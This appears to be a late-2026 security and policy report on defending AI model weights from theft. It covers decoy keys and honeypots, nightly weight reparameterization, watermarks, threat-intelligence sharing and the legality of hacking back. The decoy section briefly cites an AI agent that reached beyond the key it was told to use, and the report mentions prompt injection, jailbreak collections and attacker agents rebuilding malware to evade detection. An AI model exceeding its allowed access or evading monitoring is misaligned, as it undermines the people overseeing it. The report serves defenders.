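2. Put decoys where an intruder has to look. Good places are the file where the weight server's key used to be and the folder that lists the company's models.
3. Make sure that each decoy leads nowhere. A false key should have no permissions, and a false server should have no connection to the real ones.
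4. Restrict the list of locations to a few people on the detection team, none of whom can approve access to weights, and keep it off the main network. Tell everyone else that decoys exist.
5. Watch the decoys for a few weeks before relying on them. Backup programs, virus scanners and search tools will probably touch some. Move the decoy or keep the program out of the folder. If the alarm simply ignores the backup program, an intruder can use that program to read the file.
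6. Use permissions to keep AI agents away. Each agent should be able to reach only the folders and keys its task requires. Telling it which key to use isn't enough, as Ghifiardi's agent showed, and a list of decoys in its instructions would give an intruder a map.
7. Set off every decoy on purpose from time to time to check that the alarm arrives, and update the decoys whenever the real systems change.

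A drawback of step 6 is that an intruder who takes over a tightly restricted agent may never come near a decoy. The developer can place a few decoys inside the agent's working area, in spots its task gives it no reason to open, and accept some false alarms.

### When a decoy goes off

The system should first check that the alarm is genuine, or an attacker could forge alarms to lock out staff. Ghifiardi's system accepted alarms only from the decoy's address and required a valid signature on each one. It rejected messages more than 30 seconds old and any it had already received.

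The automatic response to decoy use should be narrow and easy to undo. Ghifiardi's system blocked only the client that had used the decoy, and only for 15 minutes. In a test on Google's cloud, it blocked the attacker's next export about 0.3 seconds after the attacker began logging in to the decoy. Another client completed all 100 of its requests.

People then take over and find out who owns the account or started the job. They phone that person rather than using the company chat. If an AI agent set off the decoy, they check whether it went beyond its task on its own or someone had fed it instructions. They also look for other alarms from the same day, because a second one makes an intruder much more likely.

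An intruder who suddenly loses access will guess that they have been detected. If the alarm involves a machine that can read the real weights, the company should block the intruder anyway rather than risk losing more of the model. Elsewhere it could move the intruder to a shadow copy of the system, as Roh and colleagues did, and let them keep working toward a false weight file while analysts trace the other accounts. Roh and colleagues tested shadows only on single web applications, and a convincing copy of a research cluster would be much harder to build. The company also needs a way to release a staff member moved to the shadow by mistake. Roh and colleagues advise operators to keep a way to do this, though their own router had none.

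### Three objections

Skilled attackers may recognize decoys, especially products they can buy and study at home. The team with the user guide avoided the alarms, and a state might too. False keys are much harder to recognize than false servers, which have to imitate thousands of details, because a false key can look exactly like a real one until somebody uses it. Even attackers who know about the decoys have to slow down or take fewer chances, which gives hunters more time. Insiders are more likely to recognize decoys, since they know what real files look like and may hear where the false ones are. For them, the short list of people in step 4 matters more than realism.

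Upkeep is a serious burden because decoys must stay consistent with their surroundings, which the NCSC says takes continuing effort. The cost depends mostly on the kind of decoy. Ferguson-Walter considers elaborate honeypots too expensive for many networks but recommends simple decoys as cheap and easy to run. AI may reduce the work. Roh and colleagues used it to plan the decoys for one application in 7 to 16 minutes for about $2. The $2 excludes the cost of the shadow and of the people who answer the alarms. A developer could reasonably start with a few dozen false keys and false weight files, and build a honeypot only if it has analysts with time to watch it.

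Colleagues may also feel that their employer is setting traps for them. Tularosa and the AI tests studied attackers, so they don't show how employees react to decoys. A company can avoid the worst of this distrust by telling staff that decoys exist, treating a first alarm as a reason to ask questions rather than an accusation, and never using decoys to tempt particular people. Planting a false key in a server's configuration file doesn't test anyone's loyalty, but sending a fake email that offers money for the weights would. Telling staff about decoys probably does little to weaken them, since warnings seem to make decoys work better.

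### The honeypot clause in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic once made decoys part of its published policy. The first version, from September 2023, listed "Effective honeypots should be set up to detect attacks" among the measures for its ASL-3 level. The same list required that employees know the company monitors their interactions with weights.

Anthropic had softened the wording by May 2025, when it put ASL-3 into effect. Its policy called for "laying traps for potential attackers," and the company expected its monitoring to include "intruder deception techniques," without naming honeypots. The July 2026 version has no such clause. Anthropic says there that it found specific lists of controls too rigid for defining future protections.

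The change removed a public expectation but is weak evidence of whether Anthropic uses decoys. The company could restore the expectation at almost no risk by stating that it uses decoys and tests them regularly, without revealing where they are.

### Changing the weights every night

Developers can also keep changing the real weights, so that if a thief gets past the decoys, pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. Brown and colleagues tested this defense.

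A server can change a model's weights without changing its output because different numbers can produce the same answer. Suppose a model uses two weights, 6 and 4, only by multiplying them to get 24. On Monday night, the server doubles the first and halves the second. The weights are now 12 and 2, and their product is still 24. A thief who copied the 6 on Monday and copies the 2 on Tuesday gets a product of 12 instead of 24.

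In a real model, the server does this with tables of numbers, called matrices. One part of the model uses two matrices, Q and K, only through the product QᵀK. The server picks an invertible matrix R, replaces K with RK and replaces Q with (R⁻¹)ᵀQ. The product becomes QᵀR⁻¹RK, which equals QᵀK.

A thief who takes a matching Q and K on the same night can also compute that product and break it down in a standard way that gives the same result whatever R was. This removes much of the disguise, but not all. To deal with the rest, Brown and colleagues put the single layer they had recovered from a 1.5-billion-parameter model into a smaller model and trained only the connection between them, which took a few dozen steps. Their harder attempt at a whole model had no smaller model to rely on.

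A thief may be able to get around the defense more easily by saving a compressed copy of the whole model somewhere on the server in one night, then sending it out over the following weeks. All the pieces would then fit together. Hunters might find the copy, which takes up 125 gigabytes in the earlier example, but the nightly changes wouldn't help them find it.

### Marks that identify a stolen copy

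To make their forensic watermark, Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit message in one layer of a model, enough to record when and where the developer had made that copy. They spread the message over many randomly chosen weights and moved each by a tiny amount:

change per weight = 6σ / √R

Here σ is the typical spread of the layer's weights, and R is now the number of weights chosen. With 10,000 weights, each moves by 0.06σ, far too little to stand out. The developer uses the secret pattern of ups and downs to add up the changes. The mark contributes 10,000 × 0.06σ = 600σ, while natural variation in the weights typically contributes about 100σ, so the developer can easily read a mark that is very hard to see without the pattern.

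Adding a mark to the weights took a tenth of a second on one accelerator, so a developer could mark each server's copy differently. The system that reruns answers to check for tampering would then need the same marked copy as the server it is checking, or it might flag the small differences as an attack.

The mark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3 percent of its raw bits changed, and an error-correcting code recovered the full message. This was a mild test. A thief who compresses a model has to repair it with more training, and the researchers used a billion tokens, about 800 times as many, to repair a small model. They also didn't test deliberate removal. A thief with copies from two servers could average them, which would weaken both marks. A thief could also rearrange the weights, much as the server does in the nightly changes, so that they no longer line up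 with the secret pattern. The developer could try to reverse this by matching the stolen weights to the original.

A perfect mark would prove that a copy came from a particular server, which would help the developer find the security hole and might support a lawsuit, but it wouldn't prevent the theft or show who took the copy. The developer also has to obtain the stolen weights to read the mark. That is possible if the thief publishes the model or the police seize a computer containing it, but an intelligence agency that runs the model in its own data center will never give the developer access.

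## Gathering and sharing intelligence about attackers

A developer learns from hunts and decoys only about intruders who have already reached its network. Other companies and governments have met other intruders, or the same ones earlier, and their findings can help a hunter decide where to look. Lee makes consuming such intelligence the first phase of active defense. He places producing it, by piecing together evidence from many incidents, in the fourth stage of his scale.

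Any developer with a few analysts can use intelligence that others have gathered about attackers, but producing it takes investigators and data. AI developers have data that most companies lack, because attackers use the developers' models to plan and run attacks.

### From a report to a blocked route

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude. The group got in mainly through device code phishing. Many cloud services let people sign in on a device without a proper keyboard, such as a meeting-room screen, by showing a short code that the person types into a website on their own laptop. A phisher starts a sign-in on their own machine and sends the victim the code with some pretext. When the victim types it into the genuine website, the site signs in the phisher's machine. A physical security key doesn't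 help, because the victim is logging in to the real site. Once inside, the group registered its own devices with the victim's organization to keep its access.

An AI developer that reads this could proceed as follows:

1. Check whether the threat applies. The group went after governments, diplomats and drone makers, but anyone can copy the method, so what matters is whether the developer's own cloud accounts allow this kind of sign-in.
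2. Search a year of login records for device code sign-ins, and keep those where the account registered a new device within a day.
3. Phone the owners of the accounts that remain.
4. Turn off the sign-in method for everyone who doesn't need it, starting with people who can request or approve access to the weights.
5. Write a rule that raises an alarm at any further attempt.

The same group took over at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used their networks to steer guests toward malware. A developer could respond by giving traveling engineers a mobile connection and a laptop that can't reach the weights.

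Blocking the group's malware would help for a much shorter time than searching for device code sign-ins. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected the malware and rebuilt it until none did. Each rebuild changes the file's fingerprint, so a list of fingerprints soon goes out of date. To escape the search, the group would have to find another way in.

### The channels in late 2026

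The table includes developers' main sources of intelligence about attackers. In it, "the 2015 Act" is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, a US law that protects some kinds of sharing.

| Channel | Who shares what | Speed | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' threat reports | One company tells the public how attackers misused its models | Months, though partners may hear sooner | The company leaves out whatever is too sensitive |
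| Frontier Model Forum | Six companies exchange vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | No published figure | An agreement that limits use, plus the 2015 Act where it applies |
| AI information sharing center | Companies and government would exchange threats to AI | No sign that it has opened | Undecided |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Companies report AI incidents voluntarily, and the agency warns others | No set time, and fewer alerts than before | The 2015 Act where it applies |
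| Joint government advisories | Agencies tell the public about particular attackers | Nearly two years in the distillation case | Agencies leave out secret sources |

Anthropic's September report covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, so the public may have waited nine months to hear about the earliest. One criminal in the report took only about three hours to go from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment. Periodic reports come too late to stop an attack that fast, but they can help a company prepare for the next one or find a spy who stays for months.

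An AI developer can see more of an attacker's activity than other victims can. A ministry that catches an intruder learns about its own break-in, whereas Anthropic found more than 20 organizations in a Russian group's planning and operations. However, a thief who wants Claude's weights has good reason not to plan the theft with Claude. OpenAI or Google is more likely to see that plan, so rivals have good reason to share what they find. If the thief runs a downloadable model on their own computers, no developer will see the plan.

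AI developers exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members all signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists those members as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers information about attempts to gain unauthorized access to models, which should include weight theft. Recipients may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving threat detection or preparing for incidents.

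The Frontier Model Forum says that information sharing has led to concrete security improvements. The examples in its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and safety protocols. Nothing in the document shows that one member's warning has helped another find a network intruder. Just Security notes that SpaceXAI and smaller companies are not members. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers.

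In July 2025, the White House called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), modeled on the centers where banks and hospitals pool information about threats. In February 2026, a CISA official described an "ongoing policy dialogue" about it and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing centers. This would probably be quicker, since they already have members, staff and rules.

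Other bodies with similar names do different work. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes a Treasury-run program, in operation since summer 2026, that collects software flaws found with AI so that companies can fix them. The program may close a hole that a weight thief would have used, but it doesn't track thieves. Muncaster's (2026) *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that an alliance led by the chipmaker NVIDIA announced plans in August for a Shared AI Findings Exchange.

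### What pooled evidence showed about distillation

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

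The distillers spread their requests to avoid detection at any single point. Some requests went directly to the developers, and others went through cloud providers or aggregators, which resell access to many models and can hide the customer's identity. Gray-market proxies known as "transfer stations" got around the developers' ban on users in China. When a developer blocked one path, software switched to another.

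After a developer blocks a group of accounts, the same kind of requests may resume minutes later through a cloud provider or an aggregator. The developer may think it has stopped the attack unless it can compare its records with those companies' records.

Pooling can also turn several weak signs into a strong one. Suppose a proxy network's traffic is two standard deviations above normal at each of four developers. About one honest network in 44 would look that unusual by chance, so no developer could safely block it on its own evidence. If the chance variations at the four companies are independent, the combined score is:

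(2 + 2 + 2 + 2) / √4 = 4 standard deviations

Only about one honest network in 32,000 would score that high. The developers must be able to tell that they are seeing the same network, perhaps from its addresses or payment cards. The variations also may not be independent, because an honest reseller with unusual customers would look odd to all four developers.

The agencies' combined view also let them see which developers each company had taken data from. Moonshot, for example, trained one model on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and another on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Neither developer could have seen the whole pattern in its own records. But request records don't show which model someone later trained on the answers, so the agencies probably had other sources too. Their advisory is therefore better evidence for combining company records with government intelligence than for sharing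 among companies alone.

It also contains a mistake in its dates. The agencies list models that they say DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. The mistake is a reason to treat the details with some care, but it doesn't undermine the main accusation.

The response was slow. According to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft accused DeepSeek soon after it released its R1 model in January 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April 2026 that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum. The advisory came five months later, when several of the models trained on copied answers were already on the market.

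### Why weight theft is a harder case

Distillation involves millions of recorded requests to several companies at once. Someone stealing weights may break into just one company, once, and leave a single odd login, so other companies would have no matching records to compare.

Sharing helps most when a thief uses the same method on several developers. Suppose a group attacks all six Forum members this way, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 percent, and a fast warning could protect the others. If the group uses a new method against each company, a warning from one does little to help the rest, and each must rely on its own 20 percent chance of noticing. A state that wants the most capable model may attack only the company that developed it, so no earlier victim could warn that company.

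Speed also matters more for weight theft than for distillation. A distiller has to keep sending requests, so a developer that learns of the campaign after six months can still stop the rest of it. In the earlier example, a thief with compressed weights needed only 12.5 days to smuggle out the whole model, so a warning would have to arrive within days.

Developers also have more reason to hide an intrusion near their weights than to hide distillation. Reporting distillation means admitting that someone misused a public service, while reporting an intrusion means admitting that the developer's defenses failed, perhaps while it is telling customers and regulators that those defenses work.

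### Is the 2015 Act in force?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is in force as of December 5, 2026, but it expires on December 11 unless Congress extends it again. The Act first lapsed on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it that November, let it lapse briefly at the end of January, and renewed it on February 3, 2026. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that the February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry. A stopgap funding bill later moved the end date to December 11, and Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave that date on November 23.

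The Act covers "cyber threat indicators," which include technical details such as an attacker's internet addresses, the flaw they exploited or the method they used. A company that follows the rules, which include removing personal information it knows to be irrelevant, gets several protections:

- People can't successfully sue it for sharing the indicators with the government or with other companies.
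- Competitors can exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between rivals.
- The government can't release the information under the Freedom of Information Act, and there are limits on how regulators may use it.
- Giving information to the government doesn't waive legal privileges, such as the confidentiality of a lawyer's advice.

The Act does not protect a company from lawsuits over the break-in itself. It also authorizes companies to take certain defensive measures.

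The Act clearly covers attempts to break in and copy weights. Its coverage of distillation is less certain, because it excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Distillers who use stolen accounts probably fall within the Act, but those who pay for ordinary subscriptions may not. The Act also does not permit competitors to exchange customer lists or prices, and evidence about suspicious accounts can resemble a customer list. The legal protection for sharing is therefore clearest for weight theft, but developers have published the least evidence of sharing information about it.

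Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. He thinks the Act's current definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says the Act would "absolutely" benefit from definitions that cover distillation.

Outside the Act, developers depend on antitrust guidance. FDD, a Washington research institute, says the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that sharing information for cybersecurity was unlikely to break the law, except when the information reveals business details or affects prices. The two agencies opened an inquiry in February 2026 into possible new guidance on cooperation between competitors, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). A company can ask either agency about a particular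 plan, but Just Security says an answer often takes months. It also blames fear of antitrust law for the lack of a coordinated response to distillation.

A long renewal of the cyber threat-sharing law has support in both parties. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want the law's protection through 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has refused to allow a long extension without an amendment to stop the government from pressuring social media companies over speech.

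The uncertainty seems to have done limited damage so far. Daniel hasn't seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organizations from starting or expanding it. AI developers are relative newcomers to sharing, so it could affect them more than it affects banks. If the Act lapses again, it will still protect what companies shared beforehand. But Congress might not make another renewal retroactive, which would leave anything shared on December 12 unprotected, so developers should have their lawyers decide now what they would still share during a lapse.

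### What sharing costs

A report about an intruder can expose the victim's weaknesses. For example, a report that someone came in through the backup software shows rivals which product the company uses and where its defenses failed. The Forum could remove the victim's name, but in a group of six, each reader would have only five other companies to guess from. The victim can usually leave out most of the sensitive details, because another company can start a search with just the attacker's address, the time of the login and the method. These reveal little about where the victim keeps its weights.

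Leaks are a greater danger. An attacker who reads a warning knows which tools to abandon, and one who has broken into any member's systems can read what all six are sending. Members should keep warnings off their ordinary email and limit who receives them. Some risk will remain because the warnings still have to reach the people who can act on them quickly.

Companies may also withhold intelligence because rivals would benefit without doing the work. A developer that spends heavily on investigators might prefer a competitor to spend its own money, or even to suffer a breach. Withholding is shortsighted if the stolen model helps a foreign company that competes with them both. A member that never contributes will also probably receive less. The Forum warns that companies will share less if telling each other about an incident triggers a duty to report it to a regulator.

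For weight theft, these drawbacks are a reason to share less detail, sooner. A developer that finds an unknown device in its login records can send the device's address and the sign-in method to the other members the same day, and share the account of how its own controls failed only with its engineers. If the finding was a false alarm, the other members have lost an hour or two of searching.

### What only governments can supply

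Companies can sometimes attribute an attack. Anthropic linked the Russian group to Midnight Blizzard, a known espionage group, partly because its findings agreed with public reporting. But Anthropic also says that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it, now that AI lets individuals run campaigns that once took a skilled team. An intelligence agency may have evidence that a company can't lawfully obtain on its own, such as intercepted messages or information from a source inside the group.

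Such sources can also provide warning before an attack begins. If an agency learns that a foreign service has ordered the theft of a particular model, the developer can lower its egress limits and put more people on the search. Police can get court orders for records from the companies that host an attacker's servers. Governments can respond with sanctions or criminal charges.

Secrecy limits how much a government agency's warnings can help a developer. The agency may be unable to reveal how it knows something, so the developer has to act on a warning it can't check. The agency can partly avoid this problem by giving the developer something to search for, such as three network addresses and a starting date, without explaining where they came from. Some of the developer's staff will still need security clearances, because the agency may have to explain how serious the danger is before the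 developer agrees to disrupt its research.

The American agencies may also have less to offer than before. Daniel says CISA has issued fewer alerts since the Act first expired, which he attributes to lower staffing and funding. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found that the White House had left CISA out of its new AI group. The Department of Homeland Security has revived a council for talks with industry, but without the liability protection that companies valued in its predecessor, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

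One proposal would make AI an official critical infrastructure sector, like energy or banking, with CISA as its lead agency. According to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), this would give developers access to a range of federal services. Until that happens, a developer should arrange its own contacts at the FBI and CISA, and make sure an official who calls at night reaches someone authorized to cut off access to the weights.

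## What the law lets a company do outside its own network

For a private company in the United States, a measure that affects someone else's network is usually legally safe only with the owner's consent or a court's permission. When a developer warns a rival about an intruder, the warning can lead to changes on the rival's network, but the rival decides whether to make them. When a developer breaks into a thief's server, nobody there has agreed to it.

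### Four questions about a measure

In *Active Cyber Defense*, Dorothy Denning and Bradley Strawser use "active defense" more broadly than Lee does, so they needed a way to tell a firewall rule from a counterattack. They ask four questions:

- Do the effects stay inside the defender's network (internal) or reach beyond it (external)?
- Does the owner of each affected network know and agree (cooperative) or not (noncooperative)?
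- Does the measure share information about a threat, collect more of it, block hostile activity or disable the source?
- Does it run automatically, or does a person have to take the key steps?

In April 2011, the FBI, the Justice Department and a nonprofit, the Internet Systems Consortium, took over Coreflood, a network of more than two million infected computers that criminals used to steal passwords and money. A federal court in Connecticut let the Consortium replace the criminals' control servers with its own. Whenever an infected computer requested instructions, the new servers sent the malware a command to stop. The operation was external and noncooperative because it affected other people's computers without their consent, though a judge had approved it. The government also chose the mildest effect that would work. It left the malware in place, partly because deleting it might have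 damaged the computers, and helped internet providers tell their customers how to remove it.

The other operation was Georgia's response to a hacker who had spent months stealing documents from its ministries. Officials let him infect a government computer where they had hidden spyware in an archive titled "Georgian-NATO Agreement." When he downloaded and opened it, the spyware sent them pictures of him from his webcam. Because the spyware ran on the hacker's computer, Denning and Strawser count it as a noncooperative counterstrike, though they add that he was complicit in his own infection. An AI developer that hid spyware in a fake weight file would be doing the same without a government's authority.

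The questions about scope and cooperation matter most to a company's lawyers. The kind of effect then helps determine the offense. Collecting information from a thief's computer may be unauthorized access, while disabling the computer is damage. Automation doesn't make an unlawful measure lawful, but it can repeat a mistake on many machines before anyone notices. *License to Hack*, a guide to recent US policy by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that AI agents make an offensive operation more likely to exceed its approved limits.

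### The measures in order

The table starts with the least intrusive measures and gives the position of a private company acting on its own under US law.

| Measure | Effects outside the network | US legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy that raises an internal alarm | None | Lawful |
| Closing abusive accounts on the developer's own service | None | Lawful under the terms of service |
| Asking a hosting company to suspend a server | Yes, by the host's choice | Lawful |
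| Decoy file that reports its location | Yes, possibly on the thief's computer | Unsettled, and riskier the more the file does |
| Lawsuit and court-ordered seizure | Yes, with a judge's permission | Lawful within the terms of the order |
| Entering a server to delete stolen weights | Yes, without consent | Almost certainly a crime |
| Disabling the attacker's systems | Yes, without consent | A crime |

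### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* lists seven kinds of conduct that the Act prohibits, and two matter most here. The U.S. Code's *§ 1030. Fraud and related activity in connection with computers* makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. A developer that logs in to a thief's server just to see whether its weights are there has probably done this. It is also a crime to send a program or command that intentionally causes damage without authorization. The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, which includes deleting a file.

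The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no exception for self-defense or for recovering stolen property. It also protects computers abroad if their use affects American commerce or communications. Intentional damage can bring up to ten years in prison if the losses reach $5,000. Victims can also sue (Doyle 2014, *Cybercrime*), and the most likely plaintiff is an innocent company whose server the thief was using.

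The Act doesn't define "authorization," and some lawyers have looked for a reading that would let victims access an attacker's computer. In a 2012 debate on a law firm's blog, Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, argued that a victim might be entitled to follow its own data onto the thief's machine. The law professor Orin Kerr replied that authorization has to come from the computer's owner, and that owning the data doesn't give anyone a right to enter the machine. Kerr's reading fits the text better, because the Act forbids access to a computer without authorization, whoever owns the files on it. In 2015, the Justice Department advised victims not to access or damage a system that appeared to be involved in an attack, and warned that doing so was "likely illegal."

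### The limits on "defensive measures"

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 authorizes companies to take "defensive measures" on their own systems, and on other organizations' systems with written consent. The definition in the U.S. Code's *§ 1501. Definitions* covers any technique applied to a system, or to information on a system, that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat. But it excludes measures that destroy, disable, substantially harm or give unauthorized access to a system or information belonging to someone who hasn't consented.

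A developer might argue that it could still delete its own weights from a thief's server because it owns that information. Even if a court accepted this, the developer would first have to get into the server, and the exclusion also covers unauthorized access to other people's systems. The argument therefore works only if the host gives the developer access, in which case the developer hardly needs the argument.

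If Congress lets the 2015 act lapse on December 11, companies will lose this explicit authorization. They could still block traffic and remove intruders from their own networks, and hacking back would remain illegal.

### Decoys that report where they are

The legal risk of a beacon depends on what happens on the thief's computer. The safest kind is a false key to a cloud account, left among the decoy weight files, because it runs none of the developer's code on the thief's computer. If the thief tries the key, the cloud provider records the IP address the attempt came from.

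A second kind is a document containing a link to an image on the developer's server. When the thief opens the document, their own software fetches the image, and the developer sees the IP address the request came from. Much ordinary marketing email works this way, so the legal risk is probably low. However, the address may belong to a hacked computer that the thief is using as a relay.

The riskiest kind is a program that searches the thief's machine and sends back what it finds, as Georgia's did. A company that planted one would probably be obtaining information without authorization. The program could also search the machines of people who stole nothing, for instance if the thief published the stolen files and thousands of researchers downloaded them.

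AI developers face this choice when they pick a file format for decoy weights. The widely used safetensors format holds only numbers and labels, so a decoy in that format can't send anything back to the developer. Some older formats can run code when someone loads the file, but a developer that used one to make its decoy report back would be running code on a stranger's computer. The developer could learn nearly as much from a false key in the same folder, at far less legal risk. Crowell & Moring advise companies to audit the decoys they already use.

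### Suing a thief whose name nobody knows

American courts can act against people the victim can't yet identify. A company sues "John Does," shows a judge evidence of the attack and asks for an order before the attackers learn of the case. Denning and Strawser mention that a court let Microsoft keep control of servers behind two Zeus botnets, which criminals had used to raid bank accounts. In December 2024, Microsoft used the same method against a group that was using stolen keys to its Azure OpenAI service to make harmful images, and a federal court in Virginia let it seize a website the group relied on.

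The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 may be the closest fit for stolen weights. It lets a judge, in extraordinary circumstances, order the seizure of property without warning the person holding it, to stop a trade secret from spreading. Law enforcement officers carry out the seizure, and the victim may not take part. The court takes custody of the material and must hold a hearing within seven days.

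These orders have less force abroad. A judge in Virginia can't send officers into a data center in Amsterdam, but can order American companies to act, including the one that runs the .com address system. Such an order helps against criminals whose operation depends on a website. Someone smuggling out weights may need only a server with a numerical address, which the order wouldn't affect. Even a quick order usually takes days to prepare.

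### Attempts to loosen the rules

Supporters of hacking back argue that the government can't defend every company, so companies should be free to defend themselves. Denning and Strawser answer that victims can stop an attack by blocking traffic, removing malware and fixing flaws, without entering the attacker's system. They would leave identifying and punishing attackers to governments, to avoid vigilantism. Their argument that victims can stop attacks this way is weaker for weights than for most targets, because blocking traffic doesn't affect what the thief has already copied. They also worry about harm to innocent parties, and this concern applies fully to weights because thieves often work through other victims' computers.

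The best-known reform bill is the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which Representative Tom Graves introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, but Congress never passed it. It would have made beacons lawful if they did no damage and opened no back door. Companies that notified the FBI first would also have had a defense against prosecution for entering an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or interrupt the attack. The defense did not cover destroying anyone else's information, but a developer could apparently have deleted its own stolen weights there. Anyone harmed could still have sued, and foreign law would have applied as before.

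A bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in August 2025 would let the president commission private operators against foreign cybercriminals, but it has not become law either. The bill draws on letters of marque, which governments once issued to license private ships to seize enemy vessels. The US Constitution still lets Congress grant them.

The White House has moved further than Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025) reported that the administration planned to enlist companies against criminal and state-sponsored hackers. In its March 2026 national cyber strategy, the administration promised incentives for disrupting adversaries' networks. But Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said he was not talking about companies "engaging in a cyber offensive campaign," according to CyberScoop.

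Five months later, President Trump ordered something much closer to that. His August 12 memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), creates a program in which vetted American companies spy on or disrupt foreign criminal groups' systems on the government's behalf. One official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security must review each operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to count as a use of force under international law. The departments can require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract.

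*Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) notes that news coverage soon called the participants "cyber privateers." The comparison is loose, because privateers chose which ships to attack, while these companies need permission for every operation.

The program's directors had until October 11 to write the operating procedures. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on October 15 that the government was still working to fill the leadership posts and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies. *Senate FY27 NDAA Opens Door to Contractor Cyber Operations* (Isenberg, 2026) describes a separate pilot that would let contractors carry out cyber access operations under the military's Cyber Command. The pilot is in a Senate committee's version of the annual defense bill, which Congress was still working on in early December.

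As of December 5, 2026, Congress has passed no law that lets a private victim hack back. The August program is in force as presidential policy, but it gives no new powers to a company acting on its own.

### What the program could do about stolen weights

A developer wouldn't have to join the program to benefit from it. The memorandum lets other businesses make agreements with participating companies and pass them threat information from their normal work. A developer's threat hunters could give a participating company the address of a thief's server, and that company could propose an operation to copy or delete the files there. Baker McKenzie's *United States President Authorizes Private Sector Cyber Operations Program* (2026) lists economic espionage among the common crimes of the groups the program targets, which suggests that weight theft could qualify.

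The thief's identity could rule out an operation. The program excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or operate wholly under its direction. A group is presumed independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* concludes that criminal groups with state support are therefore possible targets. But the program does exclude an intelligence service running an OC5 operation, so it doesn't cover the attackers that developers are least able to stop. As evidence of a government's role improves, the program may lose its authority over a case, and the military or the intelligence agencies would have to take over.

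A participating company must halt an operation if it finds that it has unintentionally targeted a system that is in the United States or controlled by an American company. Thieves often rent servers from American cloud companies, even abroad. In that case, calling the cloud company or getting an American court order works better anyway.

Participating companies could also face lawsuits. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorized activity of law enforcement agencies, but according to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), it is unclear how far this exemption protects a private company working for an agency. The law firm adds that a US government contract gives no immunity in the country where the server is. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* criticizes the memorandum for leaving out details that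 will decide whether the effort works. A developer should probably wait until these points are settled before paying for an operation against a server abroad.

### Britain, the European Union and Japan

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime whatever the motive, with no exception for victims. In December 2025, the government said it was working on a legal defense for researchers who find and report security flaws, which would be much narrower than a right to strike back. British police and intelligence agencies can hack into computers with the proper warrant.

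A 2013 European Union directive requires member states to punish people who intentionally access systems or interfere with data "without right," at least in cases that aren't minor. Each country writes its own offenses and decides what its police may do, so a developer needs advice from a lawyer in the country where the server is. European privacy law may also apply to the addresses that a beacon collects.

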